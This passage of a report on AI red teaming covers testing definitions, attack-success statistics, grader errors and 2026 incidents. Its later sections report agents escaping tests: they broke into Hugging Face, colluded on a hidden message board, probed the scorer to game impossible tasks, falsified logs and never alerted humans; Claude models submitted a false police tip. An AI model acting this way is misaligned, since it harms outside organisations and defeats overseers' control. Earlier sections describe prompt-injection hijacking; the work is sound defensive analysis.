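Even someone who accepts all these comparisons can deny that red teaming is testing, because "testing" has more than one definition. NIST's outline, released on 29 July 2025 according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), uses "evaluation" as the general term, with verification and validation as evaluations that have particular goals. Testing is one of many methods of evaluation, and NIST defines it narrowly as a "strictly specified determination" of measurable characteristics by a specified and repeatable procedure. One of its examples is counting how many inputs from a dataset a system answers in the standard way.

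The definition in 29119 is much broader. It covers activities that help people discover or evaluate the properties of a test item, and the series explicitly allows unscripted testing. The two stages of the attack on the refund assistant show what difference this makes:

| Definition | The improvised conversation that won the first refund | The 20 repeats with the same messages |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 | Exploratory testing | Scripted testing |
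| NIST's outline | Not testing, because nobody had specified the procedure, though possibly another kind of evaluation | Testing |
| Spring and Bawa | Testing, and AI red teaming if a third party did it | The same |

CISA's claim holds under 29119's definition, the one CISA's footnote leads to. Under NIST's definition, it holds only for the repeatable part of red teaming, not the improvised part. By NIST's definition, Microsoft's check for gender bias is also closer to testing than an improvised jailbreak is, since the testers used fixed prompts and a fixed number of attempts.

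The definition also requires a third party to do the work. Microsoft's red team tests Microsoft's own products, so on a strict reading none of those 80 operations was AI red teaming. Spring and Bawa may only have meant that the testers should not be the people who built the system. A contract that uses their definition should specify which meaning applies.

In the outline, NIST says that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields, and it wants the standard to avoid this. But NIST's own usage varies. Its ARIA report, published less than four months later, defines red teaming as a "testing level", alongside model testing with fixed prompts and field testing with ordinary users. ARIA's red teaming would hardly qualify as testing under the outline, because the red-teamers received a goal but no procedure, and they were later asked in a questionnaire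 whether they had needed to change their strategy.

The ARIA results suggest that fixed prompts and red teaming measure different things. NIST scored the applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

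Testing with fixed prompts showed almost no risk in the travel planner, while red-teaming showed more. For the meal planner, fixed prompts showed more risk than red-teaming did. These results are weak because there were only five fixed prompts for travel and eight for meals, so a few bad answers could change the score a lot. Still, a company using only one method would have judged its product's risk differently depending on which method it chose.

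The technology industry group TechNet (2025) suggested a more useful distinction in its comments on the outline, asking NIST to separate assurance (checking that a system meets stated requirements) from adversarial discovery (looking for unknown flaws). NIST had left most specific methods to an appendix, so TechNet also asked it to include adversarial methods in the main part of the standard, as a core step for high-risk systems.

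Microsoft divides the work similarly, and its red team leaves benchmarks of known harms to other teams. In one operation, the red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a voice scam from start to finish. A tester who began with a list of known harms might never have thought to try this. Discovery and assurance can both count as testing under 29119, so a buyer who reads that a supplier has "tested" its AI still needs to ask which of the two the supplier did.

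### NIST's unfinished drafts

On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV document as a "draft outline". The other document in the same pilot project, on public documentation for models and datasets, had just come out as a full draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the project's first. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, reports that staff are writing concrete text from the outlines and the comments they received.

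When the TEVV draft is ready, NIST plans to send it to the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's subcommittee on AI, which shares responsibility for TS 42119-2 and for Part 7, the draft on red teaming. If the subcommittee takes up the proposal, it will have to reconcile NIST's narrow definition of "testing" with the one in 29119, on which TS 42119-2 relies. The narrow definition may be dropped, because NIST wants its framework to fit ISO/IEC's standards on AI testing and is basing the structure partly on Part 1 of 29119. Once the subcommittee takes up the proposal, NIST will have no more say than any other contributor.

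NIST is also still asking for help with the vocabulary. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft from August, offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's needs. Its first question for the public is how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft terminology of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where NIST's earlier documents used "AI", so a contract that cites both should state that the terms overlap.

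### Attacks on models and on whole systems

Majumdar and colleagues cite CISA and agree that AI red teaming belongs within TEVV. They criticize red teams for currently concentrating on models, and propose that they examine seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. During deployment, for example, a red team would ask what happens if an update fails halfway. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice a slow decline in quality, and at retirement, whether old backups still contain personal data.

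In one of Microsoft's operations, testers extracted private user data from an application in three steps, each of which depended on how the developers had connected the model to other software. The testers first used prompt injections in a less common language to find out which internal functions the application had. They then used a second injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to extract the data. An attack on the model alone can miss such weaknesses. In its outline, NIST likewise warns against judging a system's security by its model alone.

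CISA would probably reply that software testing already has ways to avoid this narrowness. Testers routinely move from components to complete systems, can examine requirements under 29119 before any code exists, and use validation to check whether a product serves its users. CISA's own work on AI after deployment includes penetration tests, vulnerability scans and configuration checks. On this view, AI red teams attack isolated models because they have learned too little from software testers.

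This answer works for most of the seven stages, but not for the earliest, when Majumdar and colleagues want a red team to ask whether a problem needs AI at all. Validation checks a product against its intended use without questioning that use. A chatbot built to replace a bank's mortgage advisers could pass validation even if replacing them was a bad idea. Validation also misses long-term effects, such as changes in people's jobs, because no test before release can observe them. Counting the assessment of these effects, or of whether AI is needed, as testing would stretch even 29119's broad definition.

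Majumdar and colleagues do not report a trial of their framework, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more flaws than a thorough conventional test of the whole system. They also concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to AI, because AI behaves probabilistically and is closely bound up with society. Spring and Bawa are more confident that these practices transfer.

That confidence is even harder to justify for agents. Majumdar and colleagues warn that several agents working together may behave in ways that tests of each one would not reveal. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October 2026, CISA, NIST and a centre at the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate highly capable agents. Incident response is an established part of computer security, so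 the form of the guidance is familiar and fits CISA's argument. The less familiar risk is that the test item itself may cause the incident by acting on its own during a long task with little human supervision.

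## Measuring how often attacks on AI agents succeed

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks testers count, how often they repeat them and who decides whether they worked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has worked on two tests that show how large these effects can be. Both concern agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through an email, file or website that an agent reads.

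### CAISI's study of agent hijacking

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, covers agents built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. CAISI tested them with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. In previous AgentDojo results, this model had been among the most resistant to hijacking. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, workplace messaging and banking. Each test pairs an ordinary task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

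CAISI fixed bugs in the framework and added more serious malicious tasks, such as running an attacker's program on the user's computer or sending the user's files to a stranger. It then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

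The model didn't change, so the rise came entirely from better attacks. The red-teamers scored the attacks on tasks they hadn't used to develop them, so the higher rate wasn't just a result of tuning the attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. A company that ran only the standard attacks would have reported 11% and known little about what a determined attacker could do.

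CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely by task. Running a malicious program often succeeded and could open the way to further attacks. Stealing files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than an unwanted email. An average gives all five tasks the same weight, so a report should also list the rate for each.

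### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. This second figure presumably counts an attack as successful if it worked at least once. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which OWASP's manual calls pass@k, is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can send 50 emails at almost no cost will therefore probably succeed against an agent that resists 98% of attempts.

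The formula can be badly wrong if *p* is an average over different tasks. Suppose testers attack an agent on 100 tasks and the average success rate is 2%. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, for three patterns that all have this average:

| Pattern | 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% rate | 2% | 18% | 64% |
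| 10 tasks have a 20% rate, and 90 have a rate of zero | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| The attack always works on 2 tasks and never on the other 98 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last pattern, repeating an attack doesn't help the attacker, and the company can concentrate its repairs on two tasks. In the first pattern, every task is slightly vulnerable, so the company has no obvious place to start. Testers who try each task only once cannot tell these patterns apart.

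CAISI's results do not fit the simple formula. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of failing 25 times in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. The actual average was 80%, so some attacks must have had little or no chance of succeeding. Both figures would fit if attacks worked 71% of the time in four-fifths of the cases and never in the rest, since 0.8 × 0.71 is about 0.57, though the real pattern was probably more complicated.

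Many published comparisons are also unreliable because the attacks being compared got different numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a result from Huang and colleagues, who had reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The older method's rate was based on one response per harmful request, while the new method's was based on the best of 392. With 392 attempts, even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The two percentages therefore measure different things and do not show which method is better.

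Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how the results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. This was because many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, while others became less likely to work, so the average hardly changed. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

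### The red-teaming competition

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a public contest that the security company Gray Swan hosted in late 2025. CAISI helped with the methods for analysing the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply.

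Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), at least once against every model. They could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for grading, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, which gives a success rate of 12.8% among submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which better reflects the work an attacker has to do, but "attack success rate" could mean either figure.

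After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 attacks that had worked at least once and ran them again on all the models. The results for the models with the lowest and highest success rates in the competition look quite different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt in the competition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
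| Success of the selected attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

(The competition results leave out four scenarios from an initial round.)

Opus received about 12,000 attack attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack. Only 13 did, so the vulnerability was probably concentrated in certain scenarios, although participants also spent more effort on some than on others.

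The order of the models changed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest in the competition, but when the researchers reran the selected attacks, they succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Success rates also depended on which model the attacks had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A supplier could therefore make a strong model look almost perfect by testing it only with attacks that had worked on a weak one.

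Selecting which attacks to include in a test can greatly raise the measured success rate. In an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and just over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, and its attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time against every agent.

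Attacks that worked once often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. This is expected because any collection of successful attacks includes some that succeeded by chance. Each attack got only one graded trial per model during the competition, which the researchers acknowledge can give unreliable results.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find that out. However, they could not adapt their attack over several turns with the agent, and the organisers asked for the filters that some companies place around their models to be switched off. The rates therefore describe models more than finished products. Gray Swan had repeated the contest five times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),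 which also mentions a separate contest with prizes for hijacking agents as customers use them.

### What no success in 300 attempts shows

Suppose the shop repairs its refund assistant, and a tester then makes 300 attempts without getting an improper refund. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

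This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. If the tester picked the 300 messages at random from a collection of 5,000 known attacks, the result is good evidence about the rest of the collection, but not about a customer who reads each refusal and adjusts the next message. If one wording in 100,000 works every time, a tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 99.7% chance of missing it. A customer who finds it by trial and error can reuse it or post it online.

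CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is an example of this. More trials of the old attacks would have made the 11% estimate more precise without revealing that other attacks could succeed 81% of the time. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which also gives little reason to think that attackers run out of ideas.

A few skilled attackers can change the measured success rate considerably. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without this person, the success rates might have been lower. For agents that use tools, the researchers report a rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every attempt as independent, although many came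 from the same people and used the same ideas. The rate that a different group of attackers would achieve is much more uncertain than this interval implies.

### Errors by automated graders

Testers usually leave the grading to software because people can't read 270,000 conversations. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Checking actions is usually more dependable than scoring replies. For the refund assistant, the program could check whether the test payment service had recorded a refund.

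Harmful text is harder to grade. Two measures describe a grader's errors. *Precision* is the share of replies it flags as harmful that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated graders with the majority votes of three people on 596 replies. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many successes each grader would report for every 100 real ones:

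| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this purpose | 83.5% | 97.4% | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a general model | 81.0% | 64.8% | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 94.0% | 17.4% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general model | 88.9% | 5.9% | 7 |

So two teams could grade the same replies and publish success rates that differ by a factor of more than 15. Gao used small, freely available models and a single dataset, and did not tune the instructions for the general models, so larger graders may well do better. But high precision does not guarantee that a grader finds most of the harm.

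*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check of 6,642 replies from models under attack. One grader had flagged all of them as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on a selection in which half the replies were harmful. The researchers left out replies that the first grader rated safe, so the results don't show how many harmful replies it missed. The results also overstate how often graders err in ordinary use, because many of the omitted replies were plain refusals that any grader would get right.

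False alarms accumulate when testers repeat an attack. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a system that never fails still has a 39% chance of at least one reported failure in 50 attempts. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it appeared the most successful but came last after correction for false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of grading errors on a single attempt:

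measured rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Small grading errors distort the measured success rate most, relative to the true rate, in the safest systems, where attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the grader catches 95% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

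Grader errors can also create a false difference between two systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time, and the grader classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. But the measured success rate is 60% for one system, where the grader raises more false alarms, and 46% for the other, where it misses more successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack.

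Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes the grader missed. It also requires a precision figure from similar data. The grader with 5% false alarms would have a precision of 95% if half of all replies were harmful, but only 16% if 1% were. It is safest for people to check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged replies from the test itself.

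### What NIST AI 800-2 asks evaluators to report

In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as a set of voluntary practices for people who evaluate language models and agents. The draft covers the choice of benchmarks, the running of the tests, and the analysis and reporting of results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through its practices one by one. Evaluators should:

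- define what the evaluation is meant to find out;
- document the settings of the test, which include the number of trials per item;
- analyse the uncertainty, both from random variation in the model's output and from the choice of test items;
- share details of the evaluation, and consider giving results for individual items as well as totals;
- qualify their claims.

The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts let others check the grader and notice misleading results. CAISI has written about AI models that cheat in tests of agents, and has used AI tools to search transcripts for such cases.

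The Princeton researchers think the draft treats the number of trials too much as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times in their own tests and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They argue that evaluators need repeated runs to distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks, which engineers can then work on, from one that fails unpredictably. The three patterns with a 2% average show that the same applies to an agent under attack.

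A related report, NIST AI 800-3, describes a statistical method for this problem. NIST applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks to estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source. With enough trials, testers could use a similar method to separate the effect of the attack from that of the task.

AI 800-2 covers benchmarks, so it is less suited to tests in which people invent attacks as they go. Benchmark items are usually fixed, so nobody has to record how long an attacker worked on them. CAISI expects to publish guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for tests of agents.

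### Additions to a 29119 test case and completion report

The templates in 29119 leave room for most of this information, but a team has to decide to include it. For the refund assistant's weakness for false claims, the additions might look like this:

| Addition | What to record | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trial count | Attempts, successes and what counts as one attempt | 7 refunds in 20 repeats, each with a fresh order and a cleared memory |
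| Attacker effort | Number of people, their skills, time, access and earlier failures | One tester, on the second day, with an ordinary customer's access and one refusal before the first refund |
| Model version | Exact version, standing instructions, tools and filters | The same as in the live assistant that day |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and other settings that affect the replies | Copied from the live assistant |
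| Grader | Who or what decided, and the measured error rates | The dummy payment service's record of refunds, checked by the tester |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval and the attacks it applies to | 14% to 56%, for this conversation only |

The model version and sampling settings belong in the test case's preconditions, because changing either can change the result. As with the loan model, the shop needs an acceptance criterion for the whole series, such as no refunds in 300 attempts.

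Attacker effort fits better in the completion report, since it concerns the whole test. A manager learns more about an adaptive attacker from "Two experienced testers found no further flaws in five days" than from a success rate of 0%. The entry on residual risks should also include the possibility that a new kind of attack could still work.

The shop should base the acceptable rate on how many attempts a real attacker would get. It can also limit those attempts without changing the model, for example by passing a conversation to an employee after the third refusal and preventing the customer from starting a new one.

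## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

The shop's testers could attack the refund assistant safely because a dummy payment service recorded its refunds and the assistant had no other way to affect anyone. Test standards are largely based on the assumption that a test item stays in its test environment, as the assistant did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported agents that had affected outside organisations during tests. Containment, or keeping a test item inside its environment, has therefore become a practical problem for testers.

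Both companies' cases happened outside red-teaming. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, and Anthropic's cases come from evaluations of its Claude models and from its own use of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI used to test its models. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test environment gave the agents no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

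OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out a shared internal service, and responders find that agents had gained administrator access to it |
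| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 workers, the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

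METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

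Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. The alert that stopped OpenAI's tests came 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and OpenAI took another day to link the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs almost eight weeks earlier.

OpenAI has since restricted network access for its research systems and required stronger isolation for high-risk tests. It also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. The company says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June also reached staff, and they let the test continue.

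### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

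Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic does not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to.

Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

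Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations affected in the first three cases had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. In one of these cases, the model stopped on its own after concluding that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise.

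Such cases were hard to find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it thought might have had internet access. The scan missed a group of tests, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier change, a program that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

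### The companies' explanations and the replies

OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" with three causes: impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also points out that the models lacked the protections in its products. In its later experiments, the standard instructions and software around its products could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely.

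Some evidence suggests that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident was not rare, though the combination of circumstances that led to it may have been. OpenAI's own review found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs behind the main model went on. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

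The two accounts also differ on motive. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were after the test solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. The motives overlapped: of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. AI models classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

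METR's investigation is the main independent check on OpenAI's account, but it was narrow. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators examined only a short period around the attack (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope, but still calls the access an excellent precedent. No outsider has published a review of the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which is probably the most important decision for other testers.

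Anthropic says that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The Philadelphia police replied that their cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and called the delay unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Both statements can be true. The tip probably had little effect on investigators because the police site marked it as spam, but Anthropic could not have known that on 18 July. Outsiders cannot judge most of the other cases because Anthropic has published few details about them.

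### Duties that existing documents already contain

OpenAI's technical report does not mention 29119. That standard and the security and Japanese guides are all voluntary, so the question is what a team that followed them would have done.

Under Part 2 of 29119, the people who set up a test environment report whether it is ready. For Anthropic's partner, "no internet access" was a requirement, because the models were told they had none. Someone could have checked this in minutes by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. This is the clearest case of an ordinary duty that nobody met. OpenAI's case is less clear because its agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about, and the environment would probably have passed a readiness check.

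OpenAI had a problem with incident reporting. Its staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and 29119's incident reports are meant for unexpected events of this kind. Yet when the tests restarted on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. An incident report from May, with an owner and an open status, might have reached them before they restarted the tests.

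Security testers' rules of engagement specify when a test must stop. OpenAI is only now defining which model behaviour requires escalation and who may halt a test. This suggests that its on-call staff had no clear rule in June. A rule such as "stop if any agent gains access it was not given" would have ended the test that day or, at the latest, on 5 July.

The same practice requires written consent from outside companies whose systems are part of a test. This requirement fits the Hugging Face case poorly because OpenAI never planned to test that company's systems. It fits the Philadelphia case better because Anthropic's test used real web pages, chosen at random, without asking their owners. Reading a public page needs no special permission, but submitting a form affects the people who receive it. Using a test copy of each page would have avoided the problem.

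OpenAI already had people on call, which is part of the escalation flow that the Japanese guide recommends. The guide lets each organisation set its own thresholds for stopping a test, and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is stricter than anything in it. The guide also allows a team to ask colleagues to ignore alerts during a test. This is dangerous when the agents can break into other systems, because an alert that comes from a test may also be the first sign of a real attack.

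### Matters that the documents leave out

The documents barely cover test items that harm outsiders. An incident report under 29119 goes to people involved in the project, and rules of engagement list contacts at the client and the testing firm. Neither sets a deadline for warning an outsider whose server the test item has entered. CISA and its partners published their ten practices for agent incidents in October, after these events.

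The documents also do not cover a test item that tries to find out how testers will grade it. A refund function cannot look up its expected results, so there is no reason for 29119 to require testers to hide them. ExploitGym's agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check, so a flag obtained by cheating would have earned a pass. The test oracle could confirm that an agent had the right answer, but not that it had the skill the test was meant to measure.

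Test logs have a similar weakness, because agents can falsify what the logs record. Under 29119 and in security testing, the log is a trustworthy record because testers or their tools write it. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the output of some commands. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

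Communication between agents also undermines the usual statistics, which assume that attempts are independent. If 1,200 agents share their discoveries, one agent's success can lead to hundreds of others, and the results no longer show what a single agent can do on its own.

Impossible tasks are a more familiar problem to software testers, who would treat a task that nobody can complete as a defective test case and repair it. They would not normally expect such a task to put another company at risk, but for agents that work for days, removing impossible tasks is also a safety measure.

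### How far the lessons carry to red teaming

The lessons about containment also apply to red-team tests of any agent with real tools. They are in one respect more urgent there, because a red-teamer tries to make the agent do harm, and a successful attack may harm someone outside the test. Suppose the refund assistant could also send email, and a tester hid an instruction in a delivery note to forward a customer's orders to a stranger. If the test copy used a real mail server, a successful attack would send real email to a real address. The lessons matter far less for a chatbot without tools or for the bank's loan model, which only returns a prediction.

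An agent can cause trouble without escaping its test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Red teams that test browsing agents on the live web face a similar choice between realism and safety, although their agents may be less capable or have more safeguards.

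The lessons about grading apply less to the refund assistant, which answers a customer in a few minutes and has no flag to find. ExploitGym's agents were working toward a score, and some had several days to do it. The grading problem returns when a red team gives an agent a long task with an automated grader, or uses agents as the attackers. An attacking agent trying to get a high success rate could tamper with the record of refunds instead of persuading the assistant to issue them.

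A team that red-teams an agent with real tools could add four entries to its 29119 test plan:

- **Outside connections:** every system the agent could reach, with a check before testing and repeated checks during it.
- **Authority to stop:** events that end the test automatically, and a named person on every shift who can end it for any other reason.
- **Outside contacts:** who will warn an affected organisation, and within how many hours.
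- **Protected records:** logs, expected results and grading software on machines that the agent cannot reach.

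## Laws that require adversarial testing of AI

The standards and guides that might have helped with the 2026 incidents are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, however, legally requires companies that provide the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates.

### The duty in Article 55

*Article 55*, in a copy of the law published by the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from AI), lists four duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

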